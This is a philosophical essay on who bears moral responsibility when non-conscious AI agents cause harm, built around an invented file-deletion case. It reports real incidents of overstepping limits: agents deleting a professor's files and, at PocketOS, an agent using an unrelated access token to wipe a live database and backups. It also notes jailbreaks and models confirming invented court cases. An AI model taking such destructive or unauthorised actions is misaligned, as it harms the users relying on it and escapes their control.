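# Moral responsibility and trust when people rely on AI systems that act without consciousness

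## Tools, functional agents and the conditions of responsibility

A person is morally responsible for an act when others can properly praise or blame her for it. Most of the philosophy on the subject deals with people who act for themselves, alone or in groups, and AI agents fit awkwardly into it. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that accepts a task in ordinary words and chooses its own steps, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. It is a functional agent, meaning a system that takes in information, selects actions and pursues goals, whether or not it feels anything. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, and others can hold it to those reasons. When a functional agent that is not a moral agent does damage, people still want to know who must answer for the damage and whether anyone should have relied on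 the agent.

In one hypothetical case, a carpenter's hammer injures a bystander. In another, an office manager tells a software agent to "clear out old client files", and the agent deletes records the office still uses.

When a hammer injures a bystander, people look first at how the carpenter used it. If she was swinging it in a crowded doorway while talking over her shoulder, the fault is hers. If she took care but the head flew off because the maker had fitted it badly, people look to the maker. If the hammer was sound, the carpenter was careful, and the bystander tripped into the path of the swing, nobody is to blame, however bad the injury. A carpenter who noticed yesterday that the head was loose and used the hammer anyway shares the fault with the maker. Nobody considers blaming the hammer, because it supplied only weight and hardness, and the carpenter directed the swing.

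Each of these steps gives a less definite answer for the deleted files. It is unclear whether the manager was careless. Her instruction was vague, but no vaguer than what she might say to a clerk, who would have asked what counted as old or remembered that one of the "old" clients had phoned that morning. She only described the records to delete, and the agent turned her description into a list. It is also unclear whether the product was defective. A hammer head that comes off in normal use is plainly defective, because everyone knows what a hammer head is for. But the agent may have run exactly as its developer built it to run when it found files that nobody had opened for two years and removed them, so it is hard to identify a defect.

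The remaining comparison is with an accident, and it fits least well. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) gives the example of a storm that destroys a house after everyone has taken all reasonable precautions. The owner may want someone to blame, but all sides in the debate accept that it would be unreasonable to expect a culprit. The deletion is not much like a storm, because something sorted the records and picked these ones. If a clerk had done the same, the office would have blamed the clerk. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when blame seems fitting for what a machine did but no one can properly be blamed. Whether such gaps exist is much debated.

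The client-files case is invented, but similar incidents have happened. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, deleted them during a job to renumber pages (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Dropbox still had copies. PocketOS, which handles bookings and payments for car rental firms, suffered a more serious loss in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running a Claude model, was doing routine work in a test environment when a login mismatch occurred. The agent found an unrelated access token and used it to delete the company's live database and backups with a single command that took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and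 Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the cloud provider, Railway, took days to recover a recent backup.

The founder, Jer Crane, went through much the same steps as with the hammer. As PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports, he admitted one mistake, leaving a key to the live system on a company computer. He blamed Railway, which kept the backups in the same place as the data, more than the agent, and he complained that the vendors' advertised safeguards did not exist. When a critic accused him of blaming everyone but his own company, he asked whether a crash is the driver's fault if the driver paid for airbags and the car has none. That is a fair reply for part of the complaint. A missing airbag is a defect like the one in the hammer head, and so, arguably, is a backup stored beside the original. But the comparison does not cover the step in between, where the agent found a token unrelated to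 its task and chose deletion as the repair.

### What "responsible" can mean

People in these disputes often misunderstand each other because "responsibility" has several senses. It can mean a forward-looking duty, as when a manager is responsible for the client records and ought to look after them. In the backward-looking sense, a person is responsible for something that has happened if she stands in the right relation to it for others to hold her to account. Blame belongs to this second sense, which is the only one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* covers.

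People often have duties to deal with harm they are not to blame for. After the deletion, the manager has to restore what she can and warn the clients, whether or not she did anything wrong. Crane spent two days using a three-month-old backup and recent transaction statements to help his customers, and he would presumably have owed them that work even if the whole fault had been Railway's. The philosopher Stephanie Collins, whom Da Silva discusses, thinks missing duties are easier to deal with than missing blame. An office can appoint somebody to check all deletions starting on Monday, but no appointment can make that person at fault for what happened last Friday.

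After an event, we can ask four different questions about a person's responsibility for it. The least demanding is whether she caused it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion. She caused the explosion, but she may not deserve blame if she had no reason to expect it. A small child, a hammer or a file agent can also cause a disaster, so "the AI did it" is often true but does little to settle who is responsible.

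A person is answerable when she owes others an account of her conduct and her reasons. If the manager's clients ask why she gave this job to a program and what she checked beforehand, she owes them an answer, which may clear her of blame. Some philosophers think answerability matters more than the literature's long focus on blame suggests, because injured people often want explanations and apologies.

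A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame for a wrong or a harm. People can avoid being blameworthy either by having an excuse or by being exempt, to use the philosopher Gary Watson's standard terms. A careful carpenter who injures someone by accident has an excuse, because she is capable of deserving blame but does not deserve it in this case. A toddler who hits someone with a hammer is exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand better of a toddler. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment" lies behind this distinction, thought that people take an "objective" attitude towards exempt agents, managing or training them instead of resenting them. Engineers already treat misbehaving programs this way, but whether a program must always remain exempt is a further question.

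Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. A hammer maker may have to pay for a defective head even if nobody in the factory was careless. In *Between Hammer and Terminator*, Sileno and Zurek (2023) use "liability" more broadly, for the position of whoever has to take the blame, moral or legal, and keep "responsibility" for whoever determined that the action would occur. The narrower legal meaning makes it easier to see that an insurer can compensate the clients in full without settling the question of fault.

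### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blameworthiness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they usually take the pair to be necessary and sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what could result.

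On an old account of control, a person controls an action only if she could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones does it without wavering, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, since he acted on his own. Critics doubt that the example closes off every alternative, but it persuaded many philosophers to look at what actually produced the action. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, say that a responsible person has "guidance control", which means that her action comes from a decision process that is her own and that responds to reasons. A man under hypnosis lacks it, because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were to stop.

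The carpenter easily passes this test, because she would stop her swing if someone shouted a warning. The manager also passes it when she types the instruction, because a warning would have stopped her from sending it. But the deletion continues after she has turned to other work. If a client then calls to say that his file is still active, the manager learns of a reason to stop, but the deletion process keeps running without that information.

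Carolina Sartorio has a principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for how responsibility extends from an act to its results. If a person is responsible for X, X causes Y, and she meets the relevant epistemic conditions, then she is also responsible for Y. For the carpenter, X is the swing and Y is the broken hand. For the manager, X is the instruction and Y is the loss of the records. Nothing would have vanished without the instruction, so it is natural to say that X caused Y. Whether she is responsible for the loss then depends almost entirely on what she knew or should have known. Some philosophers reject this principle. Andrew Khoury, for example, holds that people are blameworthy only for the moral quality of their willing and never for outcomes. On his view, a manager who gives a reckless instruction is just as blameworthy if the agent happens to delete the right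 files.

The standard illustration of the epistemic condition involves a machine. John presses a button on the wall of a gym, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Philosophers have proposed four things he would need to be aware of to deserve blame: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and his alternatives. Each of these requirements has critics. For consequences, most accounts require only reasonable foreseeability, so it is enough that John could and should have foreseen the fall.

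Views differ on how exact the foresight must be. On one view, John must believe that this specific kind of event, a broken arm, might follow. On another, he need only believe that someone might get hurt. The difference matters much more for the manager than for hammers, which injure people in a few familiar ways. She could not have predicted which records would be lost, but she could have predicted that some of the wrong ones might be. The broader view therefore makes her easier to blame, increasingly so as stories like Baude's become better known.

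Ignorance does not always excuse, either. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign about what the button did, most philosophers would count his ignorance as culpable. He can then be blamed for the injury because he is to blame for not knowing. The manager, likewise, could have read the warnings about what the agent can delete, or asked to see the list first.

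Michael Zimmerman and others argue for a stricter condition, that a person is culpable for her ignorance only if it results from an earlier act or omission that she knew at the time was wrong. Few people who skip a manual know they are doing wrong, so the argument would excuse many of them. Opponents give the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though she did not think of the allergy. The example is strong, but it does not apply directly to the manager, because the babysitter once knew about the allergy, while the manager never learned how the agent would interpret the word "old". To blame the manager, one must add that she ought to have found out.

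In the manager's case, the control and knowledge conditions also start to overlap. The usual view treats them as separate, but some philosophers, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, treat knowledge as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. A carpenter who loses her grip on a hammer can lose control of it while still knowing where it will land. But much of the manager's lack of control over the file agent consists of not knowing what it will do next.

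What the user should have found out depends partly on how far she was entitled to rely on the agent. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform as needed, as a carpenter does when she swings a hammer without inspecting the head. On most philosophical accounts, trust adds an attitude such as expecting goodwill or commitment, which is why a friend can betray someone but a faulty hammer cannot.

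### The assumption of no consciousness

A being is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. The assumption under study is that the file agent acts but is not conscious. It sorts and deletes files without feeling anything about the clients. This assumption is not contradictory. Sileno and Zurek observe that evolution can build purposes into living things, and designers can build them into artefacts, without the thing needing to be aware of them.

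Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness". When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it listed its failings and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". If these systems are not conscious, as assumed here, there was no remorse behind these apparent confessions. As Sileno and Zurek write, "Exhibiting some mental state does not mean having some mental state." Both statements are also weak evidence of what led to the deletions, because the systems wrote them afterwards.

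The assumption that AI systems act without consciousness is disputed for present systems. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) that it was "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. Moral status is distinct from consciousness, though many people think it depends on consciousness. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that "we don't know if the models are conscious". The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) reports his remark alongside flat denials from others.

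One of those denials comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) begins with the sentence "AIs are not conscious." He argues that experience probably arises only in living bodies, which have to keep themselves stable to survive, and that language models have no such need. He also objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude's expressions of the same uncertainty are not evidence of anything. This objection seems right, but it would apply equally to a model whose developer had trained it to deny having any feelings, so it removes one kind of evidence and leaves open whether the model is conscious. On the biological argument, Suleyman grants that the science is unsettled and says "very likely", which is much weaker than his opening sentence.

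We can ask about responsibility without deciding whether Suleyman is right about the file agent. If he is, and there was nobody in it to be careless, what do the manager, her company and the developer have to answer for?

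## How a software agent differs from a hammer

What the manager, her company and the developer must answer for depends partly on what the file agent contributed that a hammer could not. We can't explain the difference just by saying that the agent acted and a hammer does not, because some of the many definitions of "agent" include hammers. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) notes that the sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, and hammers were among his examples. His definition covers both the hammer and the file agent, so it does not help determine who is responsible for the deleted records.

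### Interactive, autonomous and adaptable

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a narrower definition that much of the later debate starts from. For them, an agent meets three criteria. It is interactive, which means that it and its surroundings can act on each other. It is autonomous, which means that it can change its own state without an outside stimulus. And it is adaptable, which means that its dealings with the world can change the rules by which its state changes. The criteria leave out feelings and understanding on purpose, because Floridi and Sanders wanted to discuss what artificial agents do without first deciding whether they have minds. (They go on to argue that some artificial agents are moral agents too, which is a separate and far more disputed claim.)

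Whether a thing meets these criteria depends on the chosen "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer attends to. For example, a passenger who watches the road and a mechanic who listens to the engine observe the same car at different levels.

*The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013) applies the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to everyday objects as a video camera would record them over 30 seconds. A rock meets none of them, a pendulum is only autonomous, and a postbox is only interactive. Floridi does not discuss hammers here, but a hammer in use seems to belong with the postbox, since the hand moves the hammer and the hammer moves the nail. Floridi allows that a rock would count as interactive for an observer who watched long enough to see it erode. Similarly, a hammer might count as adaptable for someone who watched it for twenty years, because its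 face would wear down until the same swing produced a different blow. A free choice of level of abstraction can therefore give odd verdicts, but at any level a carpenter would use, the hammer never starts a stroke by itself.

Floridi lists the thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. Calling it adaptable is puzzling if he means the old kind, which follows a fixed rule such as switching the heating on below 19 degrees. A newer thermostat that learns when the household gets up does change its rules. But it also has a clock and can turn the heating on at six without any input from the room, so it arguably meets all three criteria, which set a low bar for counting as an agent.

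The file agent interacts with its surroundings, and its autonomy comes from how engineers built it. A language model alone takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing in between. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that an agent is a language model inside a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. The surrounding program carries out the model's output as a command, feeds the result back in as new text, and repeats, building up a record. This loop keeps the work going without the manager after her single message.

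Whether the file agent is also adaptable depends on the level at which we observe it. Floridi illustrates this with MENACE, a machine Donald Michie described in 1961 that learns noughts and crosses. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, with coloured beads in each box for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. If the machine loses, the operator removes the beads that it played. After a draw the operator doubles them, and after a win quadruples them. Eventually the machine stops losing. Somebody who watches a whole tournament, rather than a single game, sees the play improve, and at that level MENACE is an agent. But an observer who can also see the boxes and read the operator's manual sees no adaptability, because the machine follows one fixed procedure for drawing, adding and removing beads.

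The same applies to the file agent. Suppose the product saves notes on the manager's corrections. If she watches one job, she sees no change in the agent's rules. Over several months, she may see it stop touching the records of clients with unpaid invoices because she once complained, and it then meets all three criteria. An engineer at the developer can read the saved notes and knows that the model itself has not changed, and so sees a fixed procedure working from a longer file. At that level the system is not adaptable and therefore not an agent, although the same records are gone under either description.

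Floridi thinks a level that hides the code suits modern software, since its users cannot see the code anyway. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, insist on considering the designer's level as well. They argue that the designer of a program with an unmodifiable table of rules is fully responsible for its behaviour, and that even the designer of a program that can rewrite its whole table keeps a large share of the responsibility. They seem right that the user's view cannot be the only one. A label that changes when somebody opens the code is a poor guide to who must answer for the deletion, because opening the code does not change who could have stopped it. The levels are more useful for tracking what each person could see and therefore could have foreseen.

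### Action without understanding

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that language models can succeed at complicated tasks without being intelligent, which people have generally assumed to be impossible. He writes, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." On his view, these models learn and improve without understanding anything, whereas a sea wave makes a difference but cannot learn to make a better one. The abstract of a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, states that such systems solve problems without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

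Some of Floridi's original evidence no longer applies to current models. He pointed to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother, and to models' trouble with simple mathematics. The remaining dispute is largely about definitions. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, remarks that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects the "intelligence-free" half of Floridi's claim and has doubts about the "agent" half.

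The client files need only the weaker claim that a manager who sees software find files skilfully cannot assume it has any idea why they matter. She can assume this of a clerk, because in a clerk the skill and the understanding normally come together. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) examined agents much like the one in the office, which sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves. They appeared to lack the self-knowledge to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner, as a clerk does by asking what counts as "old".

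*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that the 2004 criteria also leave out goals, although people usually build artificial systems to achieve something. Accounts of minimal agency include goals. In one version, which Figà-Talamanca describes in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, a basic agent pursues goals in a way that depends on how it represents its surroundings. Such a system needs one state that works like a belief and another that works like a goal. The file agent's record that nobody has opened a certain folder since 2023 works like a belief, since it guides what the agent does and causes mistakes if it is false. The instruction to clear out old files works like a goal, since the agent keeps trying steps until it has carried the instruction out. A system can have both states without conscious experience. *Agents of Chaos* similarly uses words like "believed"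 only to describe observable behaviour.

Unlike a hammer, a thermostat has a temperature reading and a setting. These could count as a belief and a goal, each a single number, which would make the thermostat a minimal agent. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde have a stricter requirement, which Figà-Talamanca also discusses, that the goal or norm must come from within the system. The file agent probably fails this requirement, because the manager gave it the task and the developer trained it to carry out tasks. Van Lier suggests that an agent is something that things can be "up to". In one plain sense, it was up to the file agent which records counted as old, because nobody else had decided.

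### Agency by degrees

If a thermostat can qualify as an agent, a yes-or-no definition of agency is not much use for comparing it with a program that runs an office's filing. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) instead grade agency by the degree to which a system has four features. Underspecification means the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world without a human stepping in. Goal-directedness means it behaves as if its makers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning means it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

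Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the results. With a more agentic system, the researcher provides only the topic, and the system finds and selects the papers. The researcher no longer specifies which papers are relevant, and perhaps no longer can. The main difference from the client files is that a bad choice of papers is easy to undo.

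| Feature | Hammer | Simple thermostat | File agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | None: the carpenter directs each stroke | Very low: the maker fixed the one response | High: the manager supplied only the word "old" |
| Directness of impact | None: each stroke needs a hand | High | High, unless somebody must approve deletions |
| Goal-directedness | None | High: it holds one temperature | Fairly high: it works until no "old" files remain |
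| Long-term planning | None | None | Some: each step builds on earlier results |

A hammer has none of the four features. Its impact doesn't count as direct, even when the head strikes a bystander's hand, because the feature concerns action without human intervention and every stroke of a hammer is a human intervention. A thermostat scores high on two of the features, but few people worry about who is responsible for thermostats. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about factory robots, many of which run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. They count such robots as autonomous but not as agents.

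Timaite and Castelle object to grading agency at all. They hold that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property that a system has more or less of. The same chatbot can therefore be an agent for one person and not for another. They also suspect that companies benefit from persuading the public that their products are agents, because this may make it easier to shift blame onto the products.

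The suspicion is reasonable, though Chan and colleagues explicitly deny that calling a system agentic shifts any responsibility away from people. In response to the main objection, one could drop the word "agency" and keep the table. The way the office set up the software determines whether anybody had to approve the deletion, however the manager describes the program.

### The case for calling it a tool

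Other writers think AI is only a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, replies to the historian Yuval Harari, who said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan writes that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity (the last two are roughly the abilities to adjust and to examine one's own conduct), and that machines currently have none of these. Describing AI as a rival or a collaborator therefore treats machines as people's equals and draws attention away from the people who design and control them.

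This seems too quick for the file agent, which can list its steps before it takes them and try another command when one fails. If forethought and self-reaction are things a system does, the agent has some of both. If only a conscious person can have them, the agent lacks them by assumption, but that still leaves open who picked the records. The essay also mixes a claim about what AI is with one about how people should treat it, since the tool it describes "should remain firmly under human control", a recommendation nobody needs to make about hammers.

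Holtgrave makes a more careful argument in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025). He grants that AI can be described as an agent, but asks what the description adds when a human's actions already explain what happened. He thinks people mostly describe AI as an agent when they do not know how to use it. For example, citing a toaster's agency does not explain why someone burned her hair by drying it with one.

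In his main example, a painter buys a robot that paints to order. At first the complicated orders go wrong. With practice the painter learns how to phrase them and what to expect, until using the robot is much like using a brush. Visitors to the gallery still believe the robot made the picture, but only because they lack the painter's practical knowledge.

Holtgrave then turns to the philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose standard example of a tool was the hammer. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, boards are for walls, and walls keep out the weather. A hammer is a tool because of its place in this arrangement, not because of its shape or weight. AI in a hospital has a similar place, since it is for diagnosis, and diagnosis is for choosing a treatment. It looks like a strange new being when people consider it in isolation. People can use AI as a tool even though its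 workings are opaque, just as photographers use cameras well without knowing all the physics inside them. An element of chance doesn't require a second agent either, since a person who throws dice can intend to leave the result to chance.

Much of this fits the manager. After a year with the file agent, she might know that it tends to read "old" as "unopened", and she would write a better instruction. But predicting a choice is different from making it. An employer who knows her clerk well can predict which files he will throw out, but he still picks them. Holtgrave considers a human labourer, who can be both a tool on a building site and an agent, and argues that it would be implausible to explain a failed construction by the head staff's lack of practical knowledge of the labourer. Yet that is sometimes a good explanation, as when a foreman gives a vague order to a man who takes orders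 literally, even though the labourer still chose the steps.

The painter can also look at the canvas and send the robot back to work. The deletion at PocketOS, the car-rental software firm, left no unfinished work to inspect. An experienced user might have known that coding agents sometimes use whatever access tokens they find. That practical knowledge is a good reason to secure the tokens, but it concerns how something chooses its means, and nobody needs to know that about a brush. Heidegger's analysis does not remove this difference either. A clerk's job also has a place and a purpose within a practice, but knowing its purpose does not tell us who decided how to do it.

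Figà-Talamanca uses the octopus to make a different argument against the agent view. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its tentacles, and a tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after it is severed. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it must bend to bring the food to the mouth. Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacle is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but still not an agent. If a severed tentacle made exactly the same movement, nobody could call it fetching, because there would be no mouth to fetch for. The movement counts as an action only as part of what the whole octopus is doing.

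On this view, AI systems are in the same position. A self-driving car's software may change the route by itself, but it drives somewhere only because a passenger wants to go there. The software lacks "functional unity", the capacity both to generate goals and to pursue them. Figà-Talamanca prefers to call AI systems "scaffolds", pieces of the environment that people use to support their thinking and deciding. He does not rule out that a future system could have functional unity.

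The octopus example is a serious objection to the 2004 criteria if they are meant to pick out agents in the sense in which people and animals are agents. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a functional agent, which makes no such claim. The manager supplied the overall goal, but the system set smaller goals that she never mentioned, such as finding everything unopened for two years. Figà-Talamanca would treat these as "micro-decisions" within the user's larger activity, which works well enough while the smaller steps serve the larger aim. It works badly for PocketOS, because it is hard to identify any activity of the company's that included deleting its live database in the way that the octopus's feeding includes the tentacle's movement.

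Figà-Talamanca comes close to admitting that the hammer is the wrong comparison by calling the scaffolds "contested", meaning among other things that it can be hard to tell whether an action originated with the user or the system. Someone using a pen knows enough about it for the task and knows what to do when it stops working, but users of AI systems often do not.

### Which differences bear on responsibility

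One can ask whether each difference between the file agent and a hammer affects the control or the knowledge that blame requires. Whether the agent is "really" a tool matters less than expected.

When the carpenter swings a hammer, her movement determines where the head will land, apart from slips and defects. The manager's instruction to the software agent determined much less, so her control over the result depended on how well the agent interpreted the word "old". But she decided to leave that interpretation to the agent, and she can answer for that decision.

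Unpredictability affects what a tool's user could have known. A loose hammer head and a die are both unpredictable, but a carpenter knows roughly what a flying hammer head can do, and a person who rolls a die knows all six possible results. When a software agent chooses its own means, the possible results include steps that nobody has thought of, which are hard to guard against.

An agent can also act without anyone operating it. So can a washing machine, and no one finds that troubling, because the manufacturer fixed the steps and the worst outcomes are familiar. Working alone becomes a problem when the system also chooses what to do, because the user is not there to notice a mistake. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes what an agent can do from its autonomy, the extent to which it is designed to run without the user's involvement, and treats autonomy as a decision for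 developers. The file agent's developers could have made it show the manager its list and wait for her approval. She would then have made the final decision on the deletion, at least if the list was short enough to read.

The remaining differences are mostly differences of complexity. The file agent has many more parts than a hammer, its workings are opaque and it writes fluent English. A modern camera also has opaque workings, and a talking lift speaks fluent English, yet neither makes it very hard to say who is responsible for what it does. Adaptability is a borderline case. It matters when it makes the agent less predictable, so that the manager can't rely on tests from March to know how the agent will behave in June.

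No person chose the criterion the agent used to delete the records. If the developer had instead sold the office a ten-line script that deleted every file unopened for two years, the script could have deleted the same records, but someone at the developer would have chosen the two-year cutoff, and the manager could ask that person why.

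## Whether a machine without consciousness can be morally responsible

Few philosophers think it makes sense to blame a present system like the file agent, even though it arrived at the two-year cutoff by itself. They disagree about why, and their reasons affect whether later machines could be responsible. If responsibility requires feeling, a machine without experiences can never be responsible, however skilled it becomes, but if only certain abilities are required, engineers might one day build them.

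### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. A moral zombie might give to charity or betray its friends without feeling satisfaction or remorse. Affecting people for good and ill is not enough to make it a moral agent, since a hurricane does that too. Véliz thinks algorithms are partial zombies of this kind, because they take over some human decisions, such as whom to hire, and feel nothing about them.

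Her argument that they are not morally responsible has four steps:

1. A being is morally responsible only if it can act for moral reasons.
2. It can act for moral reasons only if it values something.
3. It can value something only if it can feel, which means at least pleasure and pain.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.

According to Véliz, reasons depend on values because a reason has to matter to whoever acts on it. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are not, in her view, a reason for the robot, which has only an instruction. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number attached to each. Here she follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

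If we assume that the file agent has no experiences, the argument depends mainly on the claim that valuing requires feeling. In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Véliz does not require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. She also says that psychopaths, who feel no guilt or sympathy, cannot appreciate morality, even though they can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments.

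The foot example is persuasive partly because the moral reason in it is a pain. But if the manager promised to keep a client's file, that promise is also a moral reason, and a system might take account of promises without ever having been hurt. Véliz can reply that the promise would have to matter to the system. If "matter" means that the system would feel bad about breaking the promise, she is assuming her conclusion. If it means that the system gives the promise weight in many situations, even when doing so conflicts with its other goals, a system without feelings might manage it. The psychopaths are evidence about how moral understanding works in humans, but they don't show whether it could work in another way.

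Véliz's supporting claim that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, is also dated. Today the manager can type that a client phoned this morning, and the file agent will probably leave his records alone. This may not be real persuasion, but people can no longer see the difference in such a simple exchange.

### Blame without anyone to feel it

Another argument starts from how people hold someone responsible. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, argues that praise, censure and punishment are rational only towards beings that can experience states like pride and shame. The reasoning is roughly that a responsible being must be a proper target of these responses, which work by affecting something the target cares about. An unconscious machine cares about nothing, so on this view it cannot be responsible. Véliz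 says that punishing a robot by locking it in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only someone who values it.

This seems right about punishment, since deleting the file agent would be no hardship for it. It is less clearly right about blame, since people blame the dead, who can no longer feel shame. Himma's defenders can answer that the dead could feel shame when they did wrong. That is a fair answer, but it makes responsibility depend on what the wrongdoer was like at the time rather than on how blame affects its target. They would then need an argument like Véliz's to show that a wrongdoer must be able to feel.

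Dai (2024) raises a more practical problem in *Beyond Personhood*. Holding an agent responsible means doing something, such as imposing a penalty, to shape its future behaviour. The obvious way to do this with a language model is to improve it, but Dai counts that as holding the model responsible only in a trivial sense. People would first have to decide how the model should have behaved, and it might still cause harm after they had improved it as much as they could.

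### The argument from optimisation

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets consciousness aside and argues that the way engineers build language models leaves them unable to respond to norms, and therefore unable to bear any responsibility. A norm, such as "Do not assert what you lack evidence for," applies to situations that nobody listed in advance, unlike a rule that a programmer can write down, such as "Do not output this word."

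Sarma thinks that responding to norms requires two capacities: treating some limits as ones that no amount of another good can justify violating, and stopping when such a limit is under threat. Sarma illustrates stopping with a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating from the bad readings, while the pilot stops because it would be impermissible to continue. Sarma argues that the alarm that makes the pilot stop cannot be a calculation, because a failing system cannot reliably calculate that it is failing. A second system to check the first would need a third to check it, and so on without end.

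The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, appears to exclude both capacities. People rank a language model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and further training adjusts the language model to get higher scores. Accuracy, politeness and safety are therefore all measured on one scale. If an accurate answer is worth 100 points and a pleasing falsehood is worth 101, the system will produce the falsehood. It also never stops in Sarma's sense, since a refusal is just the output that scored highest.

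People also optimise, for money or status, and most can still respond to norms. Sarma replies that evolution selected humans for reproductive success but gave them mechanisms that do not calculate it. An executive chasing higher earnings can therefore still stop at a moral limit.

This reply seems to undo the argument. Training selects a network for high reward, but when the finished network runs, it normally calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, not a reward. If selection for one thing left humans with the capacity to stop, selection for reward might leave a network with it too, and only a study of actual networks could show whether it did. The alarm is also hard to reconcile with Sarma's account of norms. It has to work without inference, like a hand pulling back from a hot stove, but recognising that an unfamiliar situation falls under a norm usually takes thought.

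Sarma's evidence about behaviour is stronger. Cleverly worded requests get models to do things that their developers trained them to refuse, and models tend to agree with users' false statements. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, after asking it whether the decisions were real and receiving confirmation. These failures are good reasons not to rely on a model to follow a norm. But they cannot show that a system cannot be morally responsible, because people also flatter and give way under pressure, and others blame them for it.

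### Mindless morality

Floridi and Sanders think software can be a moral agent, though they agree that blaming it is ridiculous. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* they call this "mind-less morality", a morality of agents that may lack free will, mental states and responsibility. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi explains that an agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source of that evil, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Being accountable in this sense therefore requires much less than being answerable, since the source of an evil need not be able to explain itself to anyone.

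Whether such an agent is good or bad depends on a threshold that humans choose. An email filter, for instance, might count as good if it wrongly blocks or passes no more than an agreed percentage of messages. The office could judge the file agent in the same way, by the share of live records among those it deletes. A hammer factory also sets an acceptable rate of loose heads, but people don't call the hammers immoral. Floridi would have to justify treating the file agent differently on the grounds that it meets his three criteria of agency and a hammer does not.

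People can modify, disconnect or delete a bad agent instead of punishing it. Floridi compares this to building higher banks along a river that floods. He also asks whether people should do this to one copy of the agent or to all of them. If the copies would behave identically, the grounds for correcting one apply to all, but they might not if the copies have learned different things. A developer whose model runs in thousands of offices faces this question after every serious incident.

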